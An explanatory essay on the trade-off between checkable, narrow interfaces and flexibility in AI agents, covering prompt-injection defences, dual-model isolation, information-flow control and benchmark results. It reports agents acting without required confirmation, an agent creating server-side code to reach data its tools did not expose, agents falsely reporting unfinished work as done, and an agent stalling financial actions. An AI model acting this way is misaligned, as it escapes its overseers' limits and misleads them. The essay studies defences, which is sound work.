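# Do narrow, checkable interfaces cost AI agents the flexibility that makes them useful?

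## What it means to narrow an agent's interface

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, toward a goal. On its own, a language model only produces text. A tool is ordinary software that the model can run, such as a search of the user's inbox or a function that adds an event to a calendar. The software developer Simon Willison described the usual mechanism in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). An agent's developer tells the model to write a line in a special syntax whenever a task needs, say, an email search. A program scans the model's output for that syntax, runs the search and puts the results into the model's next input, and the cycle repeats. People have also used "agent" to mean many other things. Willison collected 211 definitions on Twitter before he settled on a model that "runs tools in a loop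 to achieve a goal", as he wrote in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025).

An agent's interface is everything it may receive from, and send to, its tools, its users and other agents. Narrowing the interface means reducing the set of messages, plans or actions it allows. Builders do this mainly to make messages and actions checkable, meaning that an ordinary program can decide whether to let each one through. Often no person is in a position to check them. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. It found that 48% of the model outputs influenced which code ran next or ran as code themselves, and that 73% of those never reached a person.

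Narrowing an agent's interface is contentious because it may remove the flexibility that justified building an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which a developer writes the path in code and the model fills in the steps, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. It recommends agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can write the path beforehand. A narrower interface moves an agent some way back toward a workflow.

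### Five degrees of narrowing

Suppose a user types, "Read Dana's latest email and book the meeting she's asking for." Dana wrote that she wants to go over the budget and is free Thursday after three or any time Friday morning.

With free text, the model reads the whole email and can pass any wording to a tool or another agent. A program can check little more than the message's length and whether it contains forbidden words. Free text doesn't make any request impossible, so if Dana had written "whichever day suits Priya", the agent could have written to Priya.

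A fixed schema turns the message into a form with fields for a title, a start time, attendees and notes. A program can then confirm that every field is there, that the start time is a real date in the future and that each attendee has a well-formed address. The title and notes can still contain any text. Little is lost at this degree of narrowing, but some requests end up in the notes, where the calendar software cannot act on them. For example, the form has no field for Dana's request to hold two slots until she hears from a client.

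A typed interface admits only values of declared kinds. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows integers, decimal numbers, true/false values and items from a list that the designer has vetted. Dana's email becomes one slot from a list of hourly slots and the label "review" from a short list of meeting types. A program can check each value completely, and no single value can hold a sentence. The paper also caps the length of lists so that an attacker cannot encode text in a long run of harmless values. The interface cannot express anything the designer did not foresee, such as a meeting at a quarter past three or "after three, unless you'd miss your train". How much this limits an agent varies widely between tasks.

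A fixed plan restricts actions but can leave messages unrestricted. The model writes out the steps from the user's request before it reads any outside text: fetch Dana's latest email, extract a time, and create an event with Dana at that time. A program then refuses any step that isn't in the plan. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that an email cannot add a step but can still change what goes into one, such as the time or the text of an invitation. A fixed plan also rules out requests whose steps depend on what the agent finds. If the user is busy on Thursday at three, the agent cannot write back to Dana unless the model included that branch at the start.

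Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to matter little for an email and calendar assistant, because the choice and order of its actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data, provided the plan can handle details not yet known, such as a list of recipients. They are less sure about an assistant that searches and sorts files, because the result of one command may determine the next. These judgements come from case studies and are not backed by measurements, and the booking request shows how easily an ordinary task can come to include a step that depends on the data.

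The narrowest design is a menu of preset actions. The model translates the user's request into one of a few actions the developer wrote, and it doesn't receive the results. For the assistant, the menu might offer "show the latest email from a contact", "list my free slots" and "open a booking form". A program only has to check that the choice is on the menu. But the model never reads Dana's email, so it cannot carry out the original request. The user has to read the email, fill in the empty form and make the booking.

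Schemas and types limit what a message may contain, while plans and menus limit what an agent may do. Because they restrict different things, these degrees of narrowing have no strict order, and a designer can combine them. For example, a fixed plan whose steps exchange only typed values is narrower than either restriction alone.

### Why guarantees need a stated set of outputs

Suppose the builder wants to promise that the assistant never invites anyone from outside the company. The assistant connects a mail reader, a planner, and a calendar. To show that the promise holds for the whole assistant, the builder has to know what each part may pass to the next.

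Engineers write this knowledge down as a contract. In the account of Bartocci and Ferrère (2020), in *Information-Flow Interfaces*, a contract consists of assumptions, which limit the surroundings in which a component is safe to use, and guarantees, which the component's makers owe in return. Let M be the set of everything the component can do, A the set of behaviours that meet the assumptions and G the set that meet the guarantees. The component satisfies its contract if

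M ⊆ G ∪ not-A

In other words, the component keeps its guarantee unless its surroundings have already broken the assumptions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies this definition to an agent's tool calls. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Two components fit together if every output that one guarantees is an input that the other assumes.

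That last test requires a description of the possible outputs. If the mail reader may output one of 45 hourly slots and one of five meeting types, there are 225 possible messages, and a programmer can run the booking code on all of them. A hundred-word message drawn from a vocabulary of a thousand words has 10³⁰⁰ possible forms. Programmers routinely reason about integers, which are unbounded, so size is only part of the difficulty. Free text is intractable because the receiver is usually another language model, and nobody has a specification of what that model will do with each possible string.

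Weng and colleagues, in their study of call sites, say that a guarantee about a model's reply holds only where a program enforces it. They grade constraints by what can break them. A rule that exists only in the prompt fails whenever the model errs or injected text overrides it. A rule checked by code fails only if the check has a bug. A rule can't fail if the component was never given a tool that could break it. Of the constraints that developers had placed in the model's prompt or request settings, 67% were only requests to the model. Although 82% of the call sites had checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met their whole contract. That standard is demanding. A model derived each expected contract from a description of the call's purpose, without seeing the code, and human reviewers checked the result. Even so, the gap between 82% and 5.3% suggests that having checks doesn't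 guarantee that a call site meets its contract.

Checking form is also much weaker than checking truth. "Thursday, 15:00" passes every test described so far even if Dana wrote Friday. Jacob and colleagues concede that an attacker can still feed false or irrelevant values through their typed interface. Checks on permissions have the same limit. *Concordat*, by the independent researcher Sikaroudi (2026), tests an airline agent whose booking tools become available only after the customer's latest message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah". When simulated customers told it to stop asking for confirmation, an ordinary agent running on gpt-4.1 made changes without one of those words in 13 of 50 tasks, while the restricted agent did so in none. Sikaroudi notes that the zero follows from the design, because the gate and the measurement use the same test, and that the gate would also accept "yes, but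 not that one". The program can detect the word, but it can't determine whether the customer consented or whether the change was sensible.

### Prompt injection and the two-model split

Most work on narrow interfaces addresses prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data an agent reads so that the agent follows them. The model receives both the user's request and Dana's email as text and, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo*, has no formal way to tell instructions from data. If a stranger sends an email asking the assistant to forward the week's calendar before it books anything, an agent with free text and an email tool may comply. Developers have tried to prevent this with filters, warnings in the prompt and special training. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues regard these defences as heuristic and doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable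 guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models.

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request, chooses the actions and has access to the tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes it may go wrong at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

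The booking would work as follows. The privileged model requests Dana's latest email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and returns only confirmation that the variable exists. The privileged model then requests that the quarantined model be run with the instruction "find the meeting time in `$VAR1`". The controller replaces `$VAR1` with the actual email, runs the quarantined model and stores its answer as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model requests an event with Dana at `$VAR2`, and the controller puts the actual time into the calendar.

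`$VAR1` and `$VAR2` are opaque variables, so the privileged model can pass their names around but cannot see their contents. An instruction hidden in the email may corrupt the quarantined model's answer, but it cannot redirect the privileged model, which holds the tools, because that model never reads it. Willison allowed one exception, for output that the controller can verify, such as a category from a fixed list. Jacob and colleagues' typed interface widens that exception. In their calendar agent, the proposed times cross the interface as list items, while the meeting description stays in an opaque variable until it goes into the calendar.

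Isolation limits the privileged model, which cannot reason about what it cannot read. In an example from Jacob and colleagues, a model that must fix a bug without seeing the bug report can only guess. Isolation also doesn't make the contents safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that if the quarantined model drafts a reply to Dana, an injected instruction can still plant sensitive information in the draft. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", since it complicates the software and worsens the user's experience, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. Information-flow control labels data by trust and secrecy and blocks actions whose labels break a policy. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), it can provide the same isolation without a hard-wired pair of models.

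### Utility and attack success rate

Researchers mostly compare these designs by utility, the share of test tasks that an agent completes, and attack success rate, the share of attack trials in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The AgentDojo benchmark of Debenedetti and colleagues measures both. Its first version has 97 tasks in simulated workspace, Slack, travel and banking environments, and 629 security cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. Ordinary code scores each run by checking the agent's answer and the final state of the environment, because an injection that works on the agent might also work on a model acting as judge.

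Researchers measure utility both without attack and under attack, so a reported figure should say which it is. Debenedetti and colleagues credit an agent under attack only if it completes the user's task with no adversarial side effects. *SecOPD* (2026) instead reports plain task success under injection, so if an agent books the meeting but also leaks the calendar, both the task and the attack count as successes. Figures under attack can also include failures that no defence could have prevented. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) includes an AgentDojo task in which the agent has to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill's contents.

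A low attack success rate can also mislead, because it covers only the attacks that somebody tried. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter in front of the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro cut the success rate of a standard attack to zero, but attacks that adapted to the defence still succeeded in 8.2% of cases. The filter also lowered utility without attack from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss that the attack success rate does not measure. An agent can also look secure because it does nothing. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports trials in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default prompt, but the logs showed that it often put off financial actions when the instructions were incomplete. The experimenters changed the prompt to make it act.

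The most direct evidence of how much usefulness an agent loses to a narrower interface comes from comparing its performance on the same tasks with and without the restriction, when it is not under attack. This comparison can't show whether builders will keep to a narrow interface. Evidence for that has to come from what companies build and what their customers accept. A design that loses two tasks in a hundred may still disappear from the market if customers care about those two and a competitor's agent can do them. Banks may keep using a design that loses twenty if their auditors insist on it.

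## The case that open-endedness is what makes agents worth building

The case against narrow interfaces starts from what an agent is for. If a company knows every step of its refund procedure, a programmer can write the steps down, and the resulting software will be cheaper and more predictable than a language model. An agent is useful for the requests that nobody wrote a procedure for. The argument has three premises:

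1. An agent is worth more than ordinary software where nobody listed the cases in advance.
2. A checkable interface requires somebody to list the cases in advance.
3. An agent cannot handle a case that its interface leaves out.

If all three are true, making an agent's interface checkable removes the cases that justified building the agent.

### Why nobody listed the cases

Premise 1 is close to Anthropic's advice to use agents for open-ended problems, but it doesn't distinguish open-ended requests from open-ended actions. Nobody can list all the ways Dana might describe her free time, which is why the user wants a language model to read her email. The agent's output can still be just one of 45 slots, so a program can check all of it, even though the agent does something ordinary software can't.

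Some cases go unlisted only because listing them would cost too much. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, observe that many connections between online services never get built because they would cost more to develop than they seem to be worth. A language model makes that work cheap, and the code it writes can be reused. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, saw a similar effect when they let an agent keep notes while it worked through 330 tasks on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests. The notes grew quickly over the first third of the tasks and then levelled off. The average task cost 44% less than for an agent that started afresh each time. These tasks suited reuse, since each type came up ten times with different records.

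For work like this, a company needs open-endedness while the agent is working out how to do a job, and much less afterwards. The premise is stronger where new cases keep arriving, or where the agent has to replan because each step depends on what the agent has just found.

### Listing cases and bounding effects

Premise 2 is the weakest, because a program can check what an action would do without having a list of cases. For example, a few lines of code in front of the calendar can ensure that the booking assistant never invites anyone from outside the company, by comparing each attendee's email address with the company's domain. The same code works for a budget review or an event nobody has thought of yet, because the builder only had to foresee the harm of inviting outsiders.

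Bechard and colleagues, who work at ServiceNow, recommend this approach for terminal agents, which type commands to a computer's operating system and can run any program installed there. They consider a list of permitted commands, the obvious way to restrict such an agent, to be weak. In the ServiceNow runs they analysed, 97.3% of the agent's tool calls used curl, a program that sends web requests. If the list includes curl, the agent can reach everything in the platform's API, the set of requests the platform accepts from other programs, and if it doesn't, the agent can write a short script that does the same thing.

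Bechard and colleagues would rather limit what any command can accomplish. The agent would run in an isolated container that can connect only to the one platform. It would use an account with few permissions, or with read-only access if it only needs to look things up. A separate program would hold the password, attach it to outgoing requests, keep a log and refuse requests that break a rule. The researchers didn't build this arrangement. In their experiments the agent could read the login credentials, and they ran no attacks, so it is unknown how well the limits would hold.

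Bounding effects also guarantees less than listing cases does, because it covers only harms that somebody foresaw and that a program can detect from the request. The code in front of the calendar can detect an outside address, but it can't check whether Dana wanted the meeting. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant send a misleading invitation to a colleague, the code will let it through. A typed interface with 45 slots and five meeting types would leave the attacker much less room. So premise 2 is false as it stands, but a weaker version holds: the more a builder wants to guarantee about an agent's behaviour, the more they have to specify beforehand.

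### Services that never agreed on an interface

Marro and Torr's argument about interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange and use information, gives the premise stronger support. The contracts described earlier work only if somebody writes one for each component. Marro and Torr discuss services whose owners never wrote one and often have reasons not to. When a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join, its owner can keep customers by making it incompatible with rivals. The result is a "walled garden", a closed platform that makes it hard to take data or contacts elsewhere.

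Marro and Torr base their case on two observations. First, language models greatly reduce the work of connecting to an API, because a model can match the fields of one data format to those of another and write the code that converts between them. Second, a sufficiently advanced agent can perform any computer interaction that a human can. A company that offers no API still has to show its customers a website, and an agent can read the pages and fill in the forms. They call the result universal interoperability, meaning that any two digital services can exchange data and use each other's functions through an AI adapter, even if neither offers an interface for machines. A clinic could then move its appointments out of a booking service that has no export button. Marro and Torr expect lower switching costs and more competition to follow.

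The claim about websites has decent support. Marro and Torr report that the best score on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for humans. Bechard and colleagues tested four leading models and found that, with three of them, agents using a browser completed about as many business tasks as agents using the API directly. The browser was much more expensive. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a task cost $3.29 through the browser and $0.56 through the API.

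An agent can reach a service through its website, but the connection may be unreliable or unwelcome. Marro and Torr acknowledge that an agent may invent a correspondence between two fields or drop a critical one, corrupting data without anyone noticing. Many terms of service forbid automated access, and site owners have begun to resist it. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, sends suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of nonsense.

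Marro and Torr also consider restricting agents to narrow tasks that a human has approved, but reject the idea because such severe limits would undermine the flexibility that makes the agents useful. Their own proposal again limits effects, using signed documents that state which parts of a service an agent may use, how often, and what it may do with the data. A program would check each action against the document before the action takes effect, and another mechanism would halt or reverse the agent's work if something went wrong.

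Checking an agent's actions works best on an API, where each request specifies an operation. On a website the agent clicks a button, and the checking program has to infer what the button does. Marro and Torr note that web pages have no standard way to specify which actions an agent may take, and they suggest that site owners label their buttons with the matching operations. An owner who wants to keep agents out has no reason to add those labels. Effects are therefore hardest to bound on closed platforms, the ones the interoperability argument is about.

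### What agents lose when the list is incomplete

Premise 3 can be tested experimentally. In tests that involved no attacks, Bechard and colleagues gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms and varied what the agents could use. Some agents had catalogues of ready-made tools, delivered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that presents a service's operations to a model as named tools with declared arguments. The catalogue for ServiceNow had 83 tools, the one for GitLab, which manages software projects, had 81, and the one for ERPNext, a system for running a business, had 7. Other agents had a browser or a terminal. In a further test, the agent had a single general tool that took a method, a path, a query and a body, and sent the corresponding request to the platform's API.

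| What the agent could use | Tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tasks completed, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of narrow tools | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| Web browser | 72.2% | 79.9% |
| Terminal | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| One general API tool | 73.5% | 79.2% |

Much of the tool catalogue's deficit came from cases its designers had left out. Of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, 210 needed an operation that had no tool. One agent asked to order an iPad found it in the company's catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead. The terminal agent got its first requests wrong, then tried other addresses and completed the order.

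On the 444 tasks that every type of agent could in principle do, Sonnet completed 51.6% with the catalogue and 72.7% with the terminal. This gap of about 21 points is roughly half the original one, and it arose largely because the existing tools were too narrow. A tool for creating an incident might offer a handful of fields where the API accepts dozens, and an agent that needs one of the missing fields can't complete the task.

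These results support the premise that agents fail on cases their interface leaves out. They also show how poor a catalogue can be when it wasn't written for the job. Bechard and colleagues used popular open-source catalogues unmodified, and they accept that a more complete one would narrow the gap. They scored whether the requested change had happened, but not whether anything else had changed. A separate review of the agents' requests found few unintended changes.

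A fixed list of tools does not always limit what an agent can reach, which should worry anyone who relies on the list for safety. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the catalogue agent used its tools to create and run code on the platform's server, which gave it data that none of the tools exposed. One powerful tool was enough to bypass the limits of the others, and code run this way is harder to audit than an ordinary tool call.

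The result for the general API tool is the most informative for this argument. The tool did as well as the terminal and cost less, and its requests have a structure that a program can inspect. A checker can read the method and path of each request before it goes out, and could refuse every deletion or every request that would create server-side code, without anyone having to list the allowed tasks. The experiment didn't include such a checker, so it doesn't show how many tasks those rules would keep the agent from completing. It does show that an agent can use a structured interface and still handle tasks nobody listed in advance.

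### Code and commands as forms of action

Earlier work had found an advantage in letting agents write code. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) introduced CodeAct, in which a model acts by writing Python. Most agents at the time wrote their actions as text or as JSON, a standard format for structured data. A Python action can store a result, repeat a step for each item in a list, and use existing software packages. For most of the models tested, code matched or beat the other formats. At best, it raised the success rate by 20 percentage points and needed 30% fewer actions.

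Two years later, an agent that had a general API tool but could not write code matched the terminal agents, which complicates this result. Most of the business tasks took only a few requests, so loops and stored results were of little use. Bechard and colleagues expect code to matter more when an agent has to update dozens of records, which a script can do in one step. Code is also harder to check in advance, because no program can decide, for every possible script, whether it will delete a record. A checker can still block the deletion when the script requests it.

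Agents with a terminal and agents with a catalogue of tools usually differ both in what they can do and in how they must express it. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, kept the first the same and varied the second. They wrote one list of operations and their arguments for each environment, and presented it to the model as either MCP tools or command-line commands. In both cases, software translated the model's reply into the same internal action, then validated and executed it in the same way. They tested six models on simulated household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld).

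The form of the interface changed what the agents did. In 94.3% of 2,004 paired runs, the command-line and MCP versions differed at some point in their actions, errors or recovery from errors. Neither form was better overall. The command line scored higher in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and environment, and MCP in the other 8. Half of the differences were under four points, but a few were large. On household chores, Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scored 56.7 with commands and 20.1 with MCP. On shopping, it scored 59.5 with commands and 64.4 with MCP. The scores of DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model in most of the tests, never differed by more than four points between the two forms.

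Because the agents could do the same things through either interface, these differences must come from presentation, the form of the reply and the feedback. An agent that does badly with typed tools may therefore be struggling with the format rather than the restriction. Some of that loss is recoverable. Shi and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash first choose an action, which a program validated. If the model then expressed the action wrongly, it could correct the expression without choosing again. Scores rose in all six settings, by 0.8 to 9.0 points.

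The comparison is fair because both interfaces were equally narrow and equally checkable, but that also means it doesn't test open-endedness. The command line accepted only registered commands, so an agent couldn't combine programs or write new ones as it could in an ordinary terminal. The experimenters had provided for every case that could arise. Shi and colleagues therefore offer no evidence for or against the claim that agents need an unrestricted terminal.

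Comparisons of finished products are harder to interpret. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) ran a six-step software task with seven agent programs and five models, and measured how much text each agent read. In 13 matched pairs, agents using MCP read between 0.43 and 29 times as much text as those using the command line, with a median of 0.93. Three of 19 runs failed with each interface. The choice of agent program mattered more, with a 20-fold difference between the programs that read the least and the most. Agents also frequently ignored the interface they had been told to use. Someone comparing just one product with tools and one with a terminal could easily attribute a difference to the interface when it came from the surrounding software.

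### The costs of free language

So far the argument has counted only what narrow interfaces lose. Agents that exchange free text also lose something, because they can misunderstand each other. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, measured how well 32 models worked together without a preset protocol. Two agents each received a copy of the same six-by-six maze with about half the cells hidden, and a different half in each copy. They had to agree on every move before making it. The experimenters prescribed no format for the conversation beyond a phrase to mark the end, and another model read the transcript to extract the route. The score was

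(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and b is the distance still left from the last valid position. Reaching the goal gives 1, ending as far from it as the start gives 0, and ending farther away gives a negative score.

Most of the models could at least partly solve the mazes alone, and half were nearly perfect. To test whether the split information was itself the obstacle, Davidson and colleagues gave a single agent both incomplete maps. About a third of the models did significantly worse than with the full map. Virtually all of them did worse again when they worked with a copy of themselves.

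In one conversation between two copies of grok-3, for example, one agent gave positions as row and column without saying so, and the other read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so nothing revealed the mistake at the beginning. A form with separate fields labelled "row" and "column" would have prevented it.

The experiment has no condition with such a form, so it doesn't show how much of the loss a typed interface would recover. Taking turns and agreeing on each move may be difficult in any format. The best evidence that structure helps comes from the opening messages. OpenAI's o3 began with what was in effect a small protocol, setting out a coordinate system, describing its map and asking for the missing cells. When o3 was paired with the weaker gpt-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 opened and 0.62 if gpt-4.1-mini did. Two weak models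 also did substantially better when o3 wrote just the opening message for one of them.

In response to their results, Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to collaborate better rather than fix protocols in advance. They argue that nobody can define a protocol for every real situation or force one on agents that belong to different parties. This fits the case for open-endedness, since agents that can agree on a format when they meet don't need a designer to have foreseen the meeting. But if two agents invent a format as they go, an outside program can't check their messages against it unless they also declare it in a form the program can read.

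Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, make a more radical criticism. A language model works internally with long lists of numbers, and when it writes a message it has to turn that internal state into words. They represent this as a function

f : H → L

from the set H of internal states to the set L of possible texts. Many different states produce the same text, so a receiver can't work backwards from the words to the state that produced them. Agent B's reconstruction of agent A's state will therefore contain an error, and over a long exchange the errors add up. Zhou and colleagues conclude that better prompts can't eliminate the loss. They also point to earlier findings that agents sometimes report a task as finished when they haven't carried it out.

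The mathematics shows that information is lost, but not that the loss matters. To book the meeting, the planner needs only Dana's time, not the rest of the mail reader's internal state. A message that offers only 45 slots discards far more than an email does, so if discarding information were the problem, typed interfaces would be worse than free language. Zhou and colleagues propose that agents exchange structured numerical representations of their states and plans, though they concede that natural language is irreplaceable for human oversight and debugging. These representations would be harder for ordinary programs to check than English, and people couldn't read them at all. The paper reports no experiments of its own. Its strongest support for checkable interfaces is its account of false reports of finished work, since a program can compare a report with what actually happened.

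Defenders of free language can reply that better models will misunderstand each other less. In the maze experiments, larger models and those trained to reason at length generally collaborated better, though grok-3 did worse than the smaller grok-3-mini. Davidson and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so their scores probably overstate how much current models lose. But when stronger models disagreed, they were more likely to be arguing about strategy or the meaning of terms, which checking the map again may not settle. Fewer misunderstandings are also not a guarantee, because even a very good model comes without a specification.

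Better models strengthen the case against incomplete lists of tools. Bechard and colleagues repeated their tests with Qwen-3.6-27B, a much smaller model than the leading ones. With a terminal, Qwen completed 54.5% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77.5%. With the catalogues of narrow tools, they completed 31.9% and 37.1%. Gemini's lead was 23 points when the models could use the whole API, but only 5 when they were limited to the catalogues.

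## The case that checkable limits make agents more useful

The case for checkable limits is that they let an agent do more without supervision. The unrestricted agents did well in ServiceNow's tests, where nobody attacked them or had to approve their requests. But when an agent reads its user's email, strangers can send it messages, and somebody has to decide which actions it may take unsupervised.

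Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have doubts about general-purpose agents, so they ask what useful work a restricted agent can do. They propose building each agent for a single application and designing it so that any untrusted text it has taken in cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects.

They describe six design patterns that follow this principle. Three are the menu of preset actions, the fixed plan, and the split between a privileged and a quarantined model. A fourth, map-reduce, gives each document to its own isolated model, which may return only a constrained answer such as yes or no. If an assistant is collecting invoices, the most a malicious file can do is get itself counted as an invoice. In the fifth, code-then-execute, the model writes a complete program from the user's request before any untrusted data arrives, and the program then calls the tools and the quarantined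 models. The sixth, context minimization, protects against malicious instructions in the user's own request. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount, the system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

### One file assistant, designed five ways

One of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' ten case studies is an assistant that searches and sorts files on a computer. A typical request is to find all tax-related PDFs and move them into a folder called Taxes. An attacker controls the contents or names of some files.

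The simplest design gives the model a terminal. The model can then, in principle, do anything the user might ask, but it may also delete many files by accident, and any file it reads could contain instructions that make it run an attacker's code. Asking the user to confirm each command helps less than it seems to, because the user would face a stream of commands that few non-experts understand, and an attacker could make a harmful one look innocuous.

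Restricting an assistant to a menu of preset commands makes it immune to injected instructions, but removes most of the model's usefulness, because the assistant cannot read a file to tell whether it is a tax document. A fixed plan keeps more of that ability when the commands can be settled in advance, but it is less safe than it looks. If the plan contains only commands to find and move files, injected text could still make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

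In the fifth design, a controlling model has an isolated model answer "Is this tax-related?" for each file and accepts only yes or no. The controller then moves the files without reading any of them. Malicious text in a file can cause that file to be moved to the wrong folder, but it can't affect what happens to the others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think dividing the work this way might even improve the assistant's performance on tasks that suit this design.

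The safest design worth having here is therefore the per-file one, rather than the most restrictive, because it keeps the model's ability to read and restricts only what it can report. How well it works depends on the request. If a user asks to rename songs by artist and title, no designer can list the possible answers, so the titles would have to pass through as text that the controller never sees. Limits suit the coding assistant in another of the case studies less well. Its safest version sees outside code only as a formal description of the code's functions, with names of, say, at most 30 characters, so it loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. No measurements support these judgements either.

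### How information-flow control blocks an action

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that their agents can't do arbitrary tasks. Information-flow control is more ambitious, because it can leave the agent all its tools and check each action as it comes up. Most of the later work builds on the version in FIDES, a Microsoft agent design that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

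Every piece of data gets two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent derives something from two pieces of data, the result gets the combination of their labels, written

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where z is the result, x and y are the sources, and ⊔ selects the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Trusted combined with untrusted gives untrusted. For readers, the combination is the overlap. If Priya, Tom and Dana may read a budget, and Tom, Dana and Lee may read a travel plan, then only Tom and Dana may read a summary of both.

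A language model complicates this, because nobody can reliably trace which words in its input influenced which words in its output. FIDES therefore cautiously treats all of the input as influencing all of the output. The model's context, meaning all the text it is given, has one combined label, and whatever the model produces inherits that label. One untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted from then on, which engineers call tainting.

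Before each tool call, a program compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues use two basic rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if it decided on that action in a trusted context.
- The agent may send data out only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read it.

A user might ask an agent to read Dana's latest email and book the meeting she requests. The context starts out trusted because the user's request is trusted. It becomes untrusted when the agent reads the email, which anyone could have written. Under the first rule, the program then blocks the agent from creating the calendar event. It would also block an event requested by a hidden instruction, and it can't distinguish between the two. The second rule alone wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from acting, but it would stop the agent from sending the budget to anyone outside the list of readers.

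An agent isn't much use if it can't book a meeting after reading about it, and FIDES addresses this problem in two ways. It keeps untrusted text in opaque variables, as Willison's design does, but only when reading the text would taint the context. It also attaches a type to each label, so that a policy can be more lenient with an untrusted yes-or-no answer than with an untrusted paragraph. For Dana's email, the main model would have a quarantined model determine whether the email requests a meeting, with its output restricted to yes or no. That answer carries one bit of untrusted information, which is very unlikely to hijack the agent. The main model reads the answer and, if it is yes, books the meeting with the details still hidden in a variable.

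The guarantee covers direct flows of data. Someone who can see the sequence of tools the agent uses may still infer something from it, but Costa and colleagues judge that blocking these indirect flows as well would be too restrictive.

### What FIDES cost on the usual measure

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. With policies enforced, the benchmark scored some attacks as successes, but they checked these cases by hand and found that none had succeeded. Without attacks, an ordinary agent with no policy checks completed 84% of tasks, averaged over the four environments. The same agent completed 42% with labels and policy checks, and FIDES completed 50% with the checks. On the Slack tasks, the checks lowered the ordinary agent's completion rate from 93.3% to 20.0%, while FIDES with the checks completed 47.6%.

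Most of the failures happened because the policy worked as intended. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the program can't distinguish from a prompt injection. Other failures happened because the model mixed up variable names or read things it didn't need. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, handled the variables better and raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

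Taken at face value, the results show that the checks stopped every attack, but agents completed about 34 fewer tasks per hundred. That is evidence against the claim that limits make agents more useful.

### Counting the approvals as well

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this comparison is unfair. The restricted agent had to finish each task without human help, so it failed if the policy blocked even one necessary action. The ordinary agent could take any action, but outside a benchmark, they say, such an agent usually needs a person's approval before acting. GitHub's coding assistant, for example, reads files on its own but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. The ordinary agent's score therefore assumes that someone would approve every request it made.

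To count that person's work, Kolluri and colleagues define two measures. Let v(τ) be the number of actions in a run τ that the policy doesn't clear, so that a person has to approve them. For an ordinary agent without labels, this means every consequential action. If the agent attempts n tasks and produces the runs τ₁ to τₙ, then

approval load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over the runs that complete their task

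TCR@k = (number of runs that complete their task with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

The task completion rate TCR@0 is the share of tasks an agent completes by itself, while TCR@∞ is the share it completes with unlimited approvals. Benchmarks normally report TCR@∞ for unrestricted agents. Earlier studies compared the restricted agent's TCR@0 with the unrestricted agent's TCR@∞.

Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, is designed to limit the number of approvals. FIDES reveals its policies to the model only when a call fails. Prudentia shows the model the labels and policies, and requires it to explain why it needs to read a hidden text and what it will do next. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text, which relabels it as trusted.

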